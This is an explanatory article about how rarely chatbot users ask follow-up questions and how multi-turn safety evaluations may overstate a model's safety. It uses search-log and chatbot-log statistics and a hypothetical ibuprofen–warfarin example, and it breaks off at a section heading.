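# How rarely users ask follow-up questions, and what that means for AI safety evaluation

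## What is being claimed, and what counts as a follow-up?

A safety evaluation of a chatbot estimates how often the language model behind it gives answers that could hurt someone. Some evaluations send one message and score one answer. Others continue the conversation with messages that add detail or dispute the earlier answer, which gives the model a chance to correct a bad first answer. Whether that correction should count in the model's favour depends partly on how people use chatbots, especially how often they send a second message about the same thing.

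Suppose a woman with a sore back asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take. The answer gives the ordinary adult dose, which is one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, with no more than six tablets in 24 hours. This is correct and matches the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page for patients from Britain's health service. But the answer contains nothing about other medicines. The woman takes warfarin, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, and a rare but serious side effect of ibuprofen is bleeding in the stomach. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists warfarin first among the drugs to mention to a doctor before starting any type of ibuprofen. Patient.info's *Can I take 200 and Warfarin together?* goes further, advising patients to avoid the combination unless a doctor has specifically told them to take it.

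Suppose she writes back, "Is that safe with my other tablets?" This time the answer warns about drugs that prevent clotting, names warfarin, and suggests paracetamol and talking to a pharmacist. If she doesn't write back, she takes the dose she was given, which is correct, without seeing that warning.

The claim is that a test that always includes a follow-up question overstates the safety of a model that corrects its mistakes only when questioned. Such a model passes that test but fails one that ends after the first answer. Many people read the first answer and stop, so the model will do more harm in use than the test with the follow-up suggests.

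The woman is made up, but this kind of mistake is documented. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists, among other errors, an answer reporting no major interactions between ibuprofen and a common class of antidepressants. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding.

### Turns, follow-ups and probing

A turn is one user message together with the model's answer to it. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) count turns this way in *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which draws on the same collection, defines a turn as "one message from one speaker." The exchange about ibuprofen therefore has two turns under the first definition and four under the second, so counts under the second have to be halved before they can be compared with counts under the first.

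The first answer is the model's reply to the user's opening message. It is also called the model's default behaviour, a term that distinguishes what a model does unasked from what it can do. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for help that goes beyond the user's request, attributes one model's failure to "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". The ibuprofen answer is the same kind of failure, since the model left out the fact about warfarin by default but supplied it in the second answer.

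A follow-up is any later user message in the same conversation that continues the same task. If the woman next asks for a birthday message for her sister, the conversation has a second turn but no follow-up, so a count of conversations with more than one turn will include some without follow-ups. If she instead calls a pharmacist or starts a new conversation about warfarin, she has checked the answer, but the original conversation contains no record of it.

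Probing is a narrower kind of follow-up that asks for evidence, asks what is missing, or disputes the answer. The closest published scheme, in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), classifies the message that comes after an answer. Checking means asking for support or confirmation, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" Challenging means contesting the answer or proposing a correction. Accepting means going ahead without visibly doing either, so a user who privately disagrees but moves on to the next step counts as accepting. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging together as scrutiny.

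Scrutiny, as Biswas and Lin define it, is similar to probing, but the rates of the two may differ. They leave out answers that got no reply, so their rates describe only people who wrote back and exclude the woman who reads the dose and goes to the medicine cabinet. Her question about other tablets is also hard to place in their categories. She asks about something the answer left out, rather than doubting the dose or asking where it came from, so a strict reader of their definitions might classify her question as accepting the answer. It still counts as probing, because asking "are you sure?" may never reveal an omission.

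Here is how some possible second messages sort out.

| Her second message | Follow-up? | Probing? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is that safe with my other tablets?" | Yes | Yes, it asks what is missing |
| "Where does that dose come from?" | Yes | Yes, it asks for evidence |
| "The packet says less than that." | Yes | Yes, it disputes the answer |
| "I'm on warfarin, by the way." | Yes | No, it adds a fact |
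| "Can you make that a list for the fridge?" | Yes | No |
| "Thanks." | Yes, though it asks for nothing | No |
| "Now write a birthday message for my sister." | No | No |

The message about being on warfarin is hard to classify because it doesn't question the reply, yet it could easily prompt the warning. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) separates clarifying messages from those that push back, reword the request or merely acknowledge the reply. This distinction is useful because users can get a better answer by accident, without having doubted the first one, and an estimate that counts only probing messages will miss these cases.

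Follow-up questions resemble what web search research calls query reformulation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs* (Huang and Efthimiadis, 2009) defines a reformulation as "a modification to a search query that addresses the same information need". In its example, a user types "pizza Seattle", dislikes the results and tries "sausage pizza Seattle". The woman with the sore back might search for "ibuprofen dose" and then for "ibuprofen dose warfarin". A search log records only the queries, though, so a researcher has to judge whether the second one addresses the same need or a new one. Reformulation is also better evidence of persistence than of doubt, because someone who rewords a query usually wants better results and need not think that anything in the first results was false.

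Recovery here means a later answer that repairs a fault in an earlier one in the same conversation. Current work uses the word in several ways. Zheng and colleagues use it for cases where a model first withholds help from a harmless user, then gives it once the user explains. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for correcting course after a mistake, which is closer to the ibuprofen case. Whatever the fault, recovery repairs only the text, so it protects the woman only if she reads the second answer before she swallows the tablets.

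### How an evaluation scores the case

An evaluation needs a set of prompts, a model to answer them, a judge to assess each answer, and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the core of this process as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The judge can be a person, code or another language model, and it often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Careful evaluators send each prompt several times because a model's answer can vary from run to run.

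Whether the first ibuprofen answer has a fault depends on the rubric. If the rubric covers only whether the dose is right, the answer passes and there is nothing to repair. Under a safety rubric, graders would check whether the answer mentions drugs that interact badly with ibuprofen, or at least asks the user what else she takes. A defender of the model could object that the woman never mentioned other tablets and that the model answered her question. But printed leaflets carry this warning precisely because their writers can't know what else a reader takes.

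A single-turn evaluation sends the opening question and passes the answer to the judge. A multi-turn evaluation sends further messages, which may follow a fixed script or come from a simulated user, a second language model that writes each message to fit the conversation so far. The simulated user built by Laban and colleagues is given the whole task at the start and reveals it a piece at a time. Zheng and colleagues fix the type of message in advance and leave only the wording to a language model.

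Researchers have good reasons for wanting tests with more turns. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that most widely used benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks, while real users ask follow-up questions and change their goals during a conversation. The usual complaint is that tests are shorter than real conversations, but the worry about the woman on warfarin is that a test can also be longer than the conversation she would have had.

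When a conversation contains two answers, evaluators need a rule for which one counts. The ibuprofen model fails if they score only the first answer and passes if they score only the last. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) score the last answer in *DistressBench*, a test of how models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, arguing that a good point made only in an abandoned earlier reply does not help the user. They also compare the result with a rule that gives credit for a good point anywhere in the conversation, which the ibuprofen model would also pass. It would fail if the worst answer set the score for the whole conversation. Zheng and colleagues combine two rules, counting useful information from any answer and harm from the worst one.

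A scoring rule gives recovery credit if it counts a repaired fault as a full or partial pass. Either full or half marks for the ibuprofen conversation would be recovery credit.

When a test uses a scripted or simulated user, its designer decides that a second message will be sent. Laban and colleagues present their simulation as a tool for studying how models behave, not how users do, and they do not regard its conversations as representative of real ones. A simulated user can show how the model answers a follow-up question, but not how many people would ask one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that tests reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical. This guidance deals mainly with capability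 tests, but the principle also applies to safety tests, and the number of messages a person sends is surely one of those conditions.

### Four claims in one

The complaint about the second test sounds like a single claim. It contains four, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Follow-ups are rare.
2. They are rare after harmful answers in particular.
3. A follow-up would repair the harm.
4. Evaluations give credit for repairs that users never trigger.

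The claim can fail at any of the four points, though not always in the same way. If most people do write back, then it is wrong that users generally read one answer and leave. Someone could still argue that people stop replying specifically when the answer is harmful, but that would need direct evidence, because users' overall habits would not support it.

Follow-up questions could be rare overall without being rare after harmful answers. Users have little reason to question a limerick or a converted recipe, but they might question a strange answer about tablets. They also might not, because an answer that omits a warning can look complete. The continuation rate is the share of conversations that go on to one more turn, whatever the user writes. The probing rate, *p*, is the share of users given a harmful first answer who then probe it. A chatbot could have a high continuation rate and a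 *p* close to zero. The probing rate matters far more for the question of harm, but it is also much harder to measure because someone first has to find the harmful answers. A test that stops after the first ibuprofen answer scores the model as if *p* were 0, and a test that always asks about other tablets scores it as if *p* were 1.

The claim also depends on the model correcting its mistake. If the model had answered the question about other tablets by repeating the dose more confidently, the woman would have lost nothing by not asking, and the model would have failed a multi-turn test as well as a single-turn one. The two tests give different results only for models that recover after a follow-up.

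The claim also requires that some evaluation gives credit for answers to follow-up questions. If the tests in use score only the first answer, or base the score on the worst answer, then follow-ups that users don't ask can't inflate the scores. Bad first answers could still hurt people, but the scores would reflect that.

Most conversations can have no follow-up even when most users ask one. If ninety people each have one conversation and ask a follow-up in it, and ten people each have ninety conversations and never ask one, then about nine in ten conversations stop after a single turn, even though nine in ten people asked a follow-up. A gap of this kind is quite possible in real collections. The conversations that Zhao and colleagues gathered came from 204,736 internet addresses, an average of nearly five conversations per address, and an address is only a rough stand-in for a person.

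The claim requires only that most people who receive a harmful first answer don't follow up on that answer, not that they rarely ask follow-ups in general. A woman who argues with a chatbot about her spreadsheets every working day may still accept what it tells her about ibuprofen, and her follow-ups about spreadsheets won't protect her if that answer is harmful. The share of all conversations that include a follow-up is therefore indirect evidence for the claim, and the share of all users who ask follow-ups is even more indirect.

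## How often do people searching the web try again?

Researchers were counting how often people retry web searches long before chatbots existed. They use a search engine's query log, in which each line usually holds the text of a query, the time, and a code for the browser that sent it. The log doesn't show when a person stops looking for one thing and starts looking for another, so researchers divide it into sessions, which are runs of activity they treat as one attempt to find something out.

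Most methods of dividing search logs into sessions end a session once a user has been inactive for a fixed period. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (Sloan, Yang and Wang, 2015) describes 30 minutes as a common choice. Other methods start a new session when a query shares no word with the one before it. Suppose the woman with the sore back uses a search engine instead of a chatbot. She types "ibuprofen dose" at 9:00, "ibuprofen dose back pain" at 9:03, "nurofen and blood thinners" at 9:20 and "ibuprofen warfarin" at 10:10.

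| Rule for ending a session | Sessions | Sessions with one query |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes without a query | 3 | 2 |
| 30 minutes without a query | 2 | 1 |
| No word shared with the last query | 3 | 2 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

All four queries serve the same need, and only the last rule counts them that way. But if she looks up a bus timetable at 11:00, the same rule counts that search as a fifth try at ibuprofen. A short cut-off therefore makes people look less persistent than they are, while a long one can have the opposite effect by joining unrelated searches. Huang and Efthimiadis report that Jones and Klinkner tested several time limits, and that even the best, five minutes, identified reformulations correctly only 63% of the time. A method that combined several clues reached 87%.

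### The classic logs

By far the largest of the early studies was *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, by Silverstein, Marais and colleagues. It covered six weeks of traffic on AltaVista, a popular search engine of the 1990s, from August and September 1998, with 575 million queries in 285 million sessions. A session ended after five minutes without a new query. Users sent only one query in 77.6% of sessions and looked at only the first screen of ten results for 85.2% of queries. In 63.7% of sessions, the user sent one query and looked at one screen.

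Yet about half of all the queries in this log came after the first one in a session, because a few sessions were very long. Sessions averaged 2.02 queries, so the 4.5% with more than three must have averaged about 19. The longest had 172,325 and was presumably the work of a robot. When the query changed within a session, the new one had no word in common with the old one 35% of the time, so some of these users had probably moved on to something else rather than trying again.

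The studies of Excite, another search engine of the period, counted users instead of sessions. In *Searching the Web*, Spink, Wolfram and colleagues analysed about a million queries that 211,063 people sent during part of one day in September 1997. Of these people, 48.4% sent a single distinct query and 28.6% looked at a single page of results. Anyone who looked at only one page can have sent only one query, so roughly 20% of users went on to further pages of results without rewording their query.

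*Real life information retrieval* (Jansen, Spink and colleagues, 1998), an earlier Excite study, used 51,473 queries from 18,113 users. In the results Spink and colleagues cite for comparison, 67% of users sent one query, 58% saw one page, and 33% of queries were modifications of earlier ones. The gap between 48% and 67% is uncomfortably large for two logs from the same search engine in the same year. Spink and colleagues warn readers to compare the trends in such studies more than the numbers. Their own paper also needs some care, since they report a median of four distinct queries per user although 69% of users sent one or two.

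Jansen, Booth and Spink (2009), in *Patterns of Query Reformulation During Web Searching*, applied the shared-word rule to a day of traffic from Dogpile, which merges results from several search engines. They found 964,780 sessions in 1,523,072 queries, so 37% of queries continued an earlier one. This is closer to a true reformulation rate than the AltaVista figure, because a query had to share a word with the one before it to stay in the session. The rule would still miss the woman's switch from "ibuprofen" to "nurofen".

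In 2006, the internet provider AOL released a log of searches by 657,426 users over three months, with 21.0 million new queries and 7.9 million requests for a further page of results (AOL, 2006). That is about 38 requests per 100 new queries, although one user can make several of them. Mauro and Ardissono (2018), in *Session-based Suggestion of Topics for Geographic Exploratory Search*, split this log into sessions using a 30-minute cutoff and kept those that touched on topics such as schools and transport. The 945,945 sessions they kept have a mean of 1.67 queries.

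A mean that low implies a minimum share of one-query sessions. If that share is *s*, every other session has at least two queries, so the mean is at least *s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 − *s*. With a mean of 1.67, *s* must be at least 33%. The same calculation gives at least 42% for Dogpile. The true shares are probably well above these minimums, because some of the remaining sessions had many more than two queries.

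| Log | Sent only one query | Went past one results page | Modified or later queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excite, March 1997 | 67% of users | 42% of users | 33% of queries modified an earlier one |
| Excite, September 1997 | 48% of users | 71% of users, over all their queries | About 60% of distinct queries came after the user's first |
| AltaVista, 1998 | 78% of sessions | 15% of queries | About 50% of queries came after the first in a session |
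| Dogpile, 2005 | At least 42% of sessions | Not available | 37% of queries shared a word with the previous one |
| AOL, 2006 | At least 33% of sessions (reduced dataset) | At most 38% of queries (full log) | At most 40% of queries (reduced dataset) |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Someone who sends one query in the morning and another at night counts as one user with two queries in the Excite studies, but as two sessions of one query each in the AltaVista figures. The reformulation rates that Huang and Efthimiadis collect from earlier work have the same problem. They quote 28% of queries for web searches in general and 37% of queries for Dogpile, but 52% of users for AltaVista.

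In *How are we searching the World Wide Web?*, Jansen and Spink tried to compare nine logs from five American and European search engines. According to Hook's 2006 review, *Study of Search Engine Transaction Logs Shows Little Change*, they found that the share of one-query sessions stayed roughly stable over seven years, while more and more users looked at only one page of results. They had to discount AltaVista's 1998 figures on both points because of the five-minute cut-off. Hook notes that Google, already the most popular search engine, was missing. He also doubts their conclusion that people would rather reword a query than read further results, because one-query sessions were almost as common as one-page viewing.

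Some comparisons did find change over time. *A temporal comparison of AltaVista Web searching* reports that sessions grew longer between 1998 and 2002, though this could partly reflect the unusually short cut-off used in 1998. Sloan and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 32% of sessions had three or more queries, compared with 9% in AltaVista's 1998 log.

*Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (Rao, Bansal and colleagues) used a newer log, sampling a million sessions from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in May 2020. A session ended after 30 minutes of inactivity or when the user closed the browser. Sessions averaged about three distinct queries, nearly twice the mean in the AOL subset. The AOL subset covers a narrow range of topics, so this difference doesn't show that people had become twice as persistent. But the Bing figure is a good reason not to quote AltaVista's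 78% as if it described searchers today.

A more basic problem with using any of these numbers for chatbots is that one search query can lead to several sources, while a chatbot user who sends one message has read one answer. A classic results page lists ten links to sites by different authors. Someone who sends one query and opens three of the links has compared three sources, but the log still shows a one-query session.

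### When the results page contains an answer

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users worldwide. A searcher who reads the summary and leaves is much like someone who reads a chatbot's first answer and leaves, so behaviour on these pages is better evidence than the old logs.

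The main figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Pew used browsing records from 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (about 18%) produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. Pew then looked at what people did immediately after each visit to a results page.

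| Next action | Page with a summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site (the remainder) | About 65% | About 69% |

Hardly anyone checked a summary against its sources. The 1% is an undercount, because Pew matched clicks only to the first three sources cited, but a fuller count would probably be only slightly higher.

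The figures for ending a session are harder to interpret. Pew counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, a far shorter limit than the log studies used. By that definition, the woman with the sore back would end her session if she switched to her phone's dialler to ring a pharmacist, or opened a chatbot app to ask about warfarin. If she read the summary, believed it and went to a news site, she would have stopped looking without ending her session. The 26% therefore includes some people who kept checking and leaves out some who had stopped. At most 65% searched again after seeing a summary, and some of those were surely searching for something else.

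Google doesn't show summaries at random, so the comparison in the table can't establish that they make people stop. In Pew's data, 60% of queries that began with a word such as "who" or "why" produced a summary, as did 53% of queries with ten or more words, but only 8% of one- or two-word queries. Someone who asks when penicillin was discovered needs one fact and might leave quickly whatever the page looks like, while someone who types "shoes" is only starting to search.

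In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, members of the Pew team (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) fitted a regression to 91,121 visits by 647 of the panelists. The differences remained after they controlled for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits, such as always leaving quickly. For queries that didn't open with a question word, their coefficients imply that the odds of ending the session were about 60% to 80% higher when a summary was present.

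For queries that did open with one, the odds were only about 20% to 30% higher. Questions ended sessions more often even without a summary, so part of the raw gap between 26% and 16% probably reflects what people were asking. This matters for chatbots in particular because a full question is more like a chatbot message than a one-word search such as "shoes" is.

Chapekis and colleagues say their data don't support causal claims. Their regression controls for a query's wording but not for how easy it was to answer. Pew also had no record of the pages people saw, so it reran every search in April and assumed that any summary that appeared then had also appeared in March. Random errors from this method would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than reported.

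The 2026 paper reanalyzes the same month of browsing, so it isn't a replication. An experiment would settle whether summaries make people stop if it randomly chose which people saw a summary after typing a query and which got the same page without it. It wouldn't show whether stopping harmed them.

### Good abandonment

Web search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page already gave the person what they wanted. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather, reads the forecast at the top of the page and closes the browser looks the same in a log as someone who gave up.

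In 1998, Silverstein and colleagues couldn't say how many of their one-query, one-screen sessions were short because the need was easily met, because the user "gave up in despair", or because the user didn't know that changing the query might help. Spink and colleagues asked the same question about Excite and also concluded that logs alone couldn't answer it.

The Bing data suggest that a short session doesn't necessarily mean the user found what they needed. Rao and colleagues found that sessions about software engineering averaged 2.2 distinct queries, against 3.1 for other sessions. Yet the software engineering queries led slightly less often to a click that held the reader for more than 30 seconds, a common sign of a useful page, and Rao and colleagues conclude that general search engines serve programmers less well. The other sessions may have been longer simply because they included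 searches for several unrelated things.

Rewording a query isn't a clear sign of failure either. Huang and Efthimiadis found that some kinds of rewording help most when the earlier results were already useful, so some people who try again are building on a good answer.

Asking users how satisfied they were can show whether they left a page contented or frustrated. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) introduces a dataset that pairs users' behaviour on pages containing AI Overviews with their ratings of the overviews on a five-point scale. In their paper on *Qilin*, a dataset from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) describe the effect of direct answers on user satisfaction as largely unstudied.

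Satisfaction is the wrong test for safety, though. The woman on warfarin might well rate her ibuprofen answer five out of five, and her exit would count as good abandonment even though she was still in danger. Judging whether an exit was safe requires someone who knows what the answer should have contained, and clicks and ratings don't provide that knowledge.

### Do people persist when more is at stake?

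The overall rates would matter less if people reliably kept going when an answer was wrong or when a mistake could hurt them. There is some evidence that the task affects how people search. Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski (2012), in *Ordinary Search Engine Users Carrying Out Complex Search Tasks*, gave 56 people in a Hamburg laboratory seven simple tasks, such as finding out when the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born, and five complex ones, such as gathering half a page on politics and living conditions in Kazakhstan. People's search behaviour differed significantly between the two kinds.

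But many questions that look simple are dangerous to get wrong. Nobody in Hamburg would have been hurt by a mistake about Kazakhstan, but someone could be hurt by a wrong answer to "How much ibuprofen can I take?" Like the question about the composer, it seems to have one short answer on one page. If people decide how long to search by how complicated a question looks, they will stop early on questions like this.

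Health searches may also be especially likely to return a ready-made answer. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Hu and colleagues in which AI Overviews appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, compared with 18% of all searches in the Pew data. The two figures come from different samples of queries, so they are only roughly comparable. The audit also found that the summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical safeguards or warnings, as the ibuprofen answer does.

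Hu and colleagues audited the summaries but didn't study what parents did after reading them. Pew's 26% is an average over every kind of search, and the regression doesn't include a variable for health. The rate for parents could be lower if worried people check more, or higher if a confidently worded paragraph at the top of the page reassures them.

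## How often do people send a chatbot a second message?

Follow-up messages are easier to count in chatbot logs than in search logs, because chatbot software usually records where each conversation begins and ends. But the companies with the largest logs keep them private, so the public figures come from smaller collections, and they vary widely. On two free research websites, roughly 60% or more of conversations ended after the first answer. Among people who donated their full ChatGPT histories, the average conversation had six turns.

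### The main collections

About 41% of the conversations in WildChat have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Zhao and colleagues collected them by offering free access to ChatGPT on a public website, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M.

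*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 models. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report that 67% of these conversations ended after one user message and one reply. They call these two-turn conversations because they count each message as a turn.

Other researchers studied people's own use of commercial chatbots. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues gathered conversations that users had published as links. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to obtain their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States. Jin and colleagues instead paid 1,058 participants to do two tasks of their choice with a chatbot, with ten minutes for each.

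| Collection | Source | Dates | Users | One turn | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | April 2023 to May 2024 | Visitors to a free website | 59% | 1 | 2.5 |
| WildChat-4.8M | Karnam and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | Visitors to a free website | At least 35% | – | 1.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Released 2023 | Visitors to a site for trying out models | 67% | 1 | 2.0 |
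| ShareChat | Yan and colleagues | April 2023 to October 2025 | People who published a link | At most 50% | 2 | 4.6 |
| InVivoGPT | Karnam and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2026 | Paid donors with at least 100 conversations each | – | – | 6.0 |
| Finance and health study (full data) | Wang and colleagues | July to October 2025 | Paid donors | – | – | 2.8 per topic |
| ThoughtTrace | Jin and colleagues | 2026 | Paid participants with set time limits | – | 4 | 4.0 |

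The "at least" figure comes from the same calculation as the minimums for Dogpile and AOL. The "at most" figure follows from the median of two, which means that no more than half of the conversations stopped at one.

The mean of six turns doesn't show that most donors' conversations continue past the first turn, because a few very long conversations can raise a mean substantially. If 55% of the donated conversations had a single turn, the rest would need to average only about 12 turns to bring the overall mean to six, which is entirely possible with a standard deviation of 17.8.

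The two WildChat rows also suggest that conversations are not getting longer everywhere. If the larger release includes all of the first one, the conversations added since May 2024 average 1.4 turns, and at least 59% of them had just one. Perhaps the site attracted different users as free access to good models became easier to find elsewhere.

### How each sample is skewed

Free research websites attract people who want to see what a model can do. Someone who tests a model with a riddle may have no reason to write again after reading the answer. These sites also tell users that they record conversations, and Karnam and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both worry that this changes how people behave. A woman with a back problem, for example, might well prefer not to list her medicines on a site that will publish them. Both effects probably make conversations shorter than they are on ordinary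 chatbots.

WildChat conversations are also mostly about writing. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of a sample of conversations and found that 61.9% were requests for help with writing or other creative work, 6.7% concerned coding and 6.3% were requests for facts, like the ibuprofen question. The 41% continuation rate therefore largely reflects people drafting stories and letters, who have an obvious reason to ask for another version.

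Published links have the opposite bias, toward long conversations. People share a conversation because something in it was funny, useful or alarming, and a long exchange has more chances to be any of these. Yan and colleagues found the links through internet archives, so a conversation had to be both shared and archived to be included. They argue that an advantage of this method is that users had no reason to perform for researchers, because they decided to publish only after the conversation was over.

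Donated histories avoid both of these problems because they include dull conversations as well as memorable ones, and the donors didn't expect to share them at the time. But donors may not behave like other users, such as people who open ChatGPT twice a month. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and recruited them through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for money. Their average donor had 461 conversations.

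Heavy use explains only part of the difference. Karnam and colleagues randomly sampled 300 WildChat users who met the same activity threshold as the donors. These users had about as many conversations as the donors but averaged only 2.6 turns in each. Restricting WildChat to its heaviest users therefore closes about a fifth of the gap between 1.7 and 6.0. Some of these users may be offices sharing one internet address, or programs, which would make the comparison less reliable.

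A likelier explanation is that people return to old conversations when the chatbot saves them. The donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from start to finish, compared with 0.4 hours for WildChat's heavy users. Someone who returns to a conversation the next morning adds turns to it, even if they have changed the subject.

Wang and colleagues split long histories into topics. They left sessions of ten or fewer messages whole. In longer sessions, they started a new topic when a message of reasonable length shared no uncommon word with the previous message. This gave about 395,000 topics from 1.1 million messages, or 2.8 messages per topic. The method has the same weakness as the shared-word rule for search sessions.

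Jin and colleagues labelled the messages instead of counting turns, and found that about one in six messages after the first was a completely new request. If that proportion held elsewhere, counting turns would overstate follow-ups, but not by enough to explain the differences between the collections.

### Conversations, turns and users

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a good example of how much depends on the unit. Single-turn conversations make up 67% of its conversations. But each of them contributes only one turn, while the average conversation has 2.02, so they account for only 0.67 / 2.02, or 33%, of all turns. Both of these statements are true of the same data:

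- Two-thirds of conversations end after the first answer.
- Two-thirds of answers belong to conversations that went on past the first answer.

Conversations in the collection average 2.02 turns, so about half of all the answers are first answers. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged six turns per conversation, so only a sixth of the answers they received were first answers. If a company's users were like these donors, and it checked a random sample of its answers for safety, it would mostly be checking later answers, even if a large share of conversations ended after one turn.

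People who send a second message are much more likely to continue than people who have sent only one. In WildChat, 41% of conversations have a second turn and 3.7%, or one in 27, have an eleventh. If every conversation had the same 41% chance of continuing after each turn, only about one in 7,500 (0.41^10) would go past ten turns. On average, about 77% of conversations continued at each step between the second turn and the eleventh, so the largest drop comes right after the first answer.

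The share of users who have never sent a second message can be lower than the share of conversations that stop after one turn. If 67% of conversations stop after one turn, and each of a user's conversations does so independently of the others, the chance that the user has never continued a conversation is 0.67 raised to the number of conversations they have had.

| Conversations so far | Chance of never having continued one |
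|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 13.5% |
| 15 | 0.2% |
| 60 | Practically zero |

The last two rows correspond to real people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median donor had 60 conversations, and a quarter had 15 or fewer.

The assumption of independence is surely false, since some people like to chat and others don't. Suppose instead that 60% of users never send a second message, while the other 40% do so in 82.5% of their conversations. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall continuation rate is again 33%, but now most users never follow up. With five conversations each, a 33% continuation rate is compatible with anything from 0% to 67% of users never following up, and conversation-level data cannot narrow that range.

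Measuring how often people send a second message requires each person's own record, but a short record can be misleading, as in WildChat-4.8M. Nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, so the share of them who never sent a second message is the share of their conversations that ended after one message. If that share is close to the 59% in the first WildChat release, most visitors to the site never sent a second message there. But many of these people presumably used other chatbots too, and some may be counted again under a new internet address.

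The claim that "most users never ask a follow-up" may be true of visitors to a free website, but it is almost certainly false of people who use a chatbot every week. A safer claim is that most conversations on the free research sites ended after one answer. Researchers could get a proper figure for users from the donated histories by calculating the share of each person's conversations that ended after one turn and how much that share varies between people.

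Heavy use also raises the chance of getting at least one bad answer. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a study of the health conversations in the same four-country data, a language model judge rated about one in five conversations as high-risk, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users, depending on the country, had at least one. Someone who uses a chatbot often enough will probably have sent a follow-up and received a dangerous answer, though not necessarily in the same conversation.

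### Different services and tasks

Conversation length varies widely among the several commercial services in ShareChat. Conversations with Perplexity, which searches the web and lists its sources beside the answer, average 1.41 turns, compared with 5.28 for ChatGPT. This average implies that at least 59% of the Perplexity conversations had only one turn.

A second set of figures allows a closer estimate of the share of conversations that continue past the first message. Yan and colleagues give the mean length of a conversation, and Biswas and Lin give the mean number of follow-up messages in ShareChat conversations that had at least one. If a share *c* of conversations continue, for *k* further turns on average, the mean length is 1 + *ck*, so *c* is (mean length − 1) / *k*.

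| Service | Mean turns | Mean further turns if continued | Median further turns if continued | Implied share that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 7.5 | 3 | 57% |
| Grok | 3.69 | 6.2 | 3 | 43% |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 11.2 | 3 | 35% |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.6 | 1 | 26% |

These estimates are rough because Biswas and Lin used only exchanges in English, while the mean lengths cover all languages. Weighted by the number of conversations on each service, the estimates imply that about 51% of conversations continue, which is consistent with the overall median of two. The estimate for Gemini is the least reliable, since a few very long conversations could account for its high mean.

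If the estimates are roughly right, about three in four shared Perplexity conversations stopped after one answer. Some of those users may still have checked the answer, since they can open a listed source instead of asking another question. People may also ask Perplexity different kinds of questions. A factual query such as the one about ibuprofen is more like typical Perplexity use than like the story-writing that fills much of WildChat, so I expect its continuation rate to be closer to 26% than to 57%.

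Coding may produce longer conversations than brainstorming, because code that fails to run gives the user a reason to write back. Jin and colleagues say iterative coding, research and planning are making conversations longer, but they are describing a trend in use, not reporting the number of turns for each task.

Figures for narrower tools fit the idea that people continue when they can see they aren't finished. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers a customer-service chatbot, where people know if their problem is still unsolved. Only 24.3% of 4,000 real conversations had a single user message, and the median was three, compared with six for simulated customers. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about plans made by software. Half of the conversations with it stopped after one question and one answer, although the mean was about two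 turns.

The woman on warfarin, by contrast, can't see that she isn't finished, because her answer looks complete.

### When the chatbot suggests the next question

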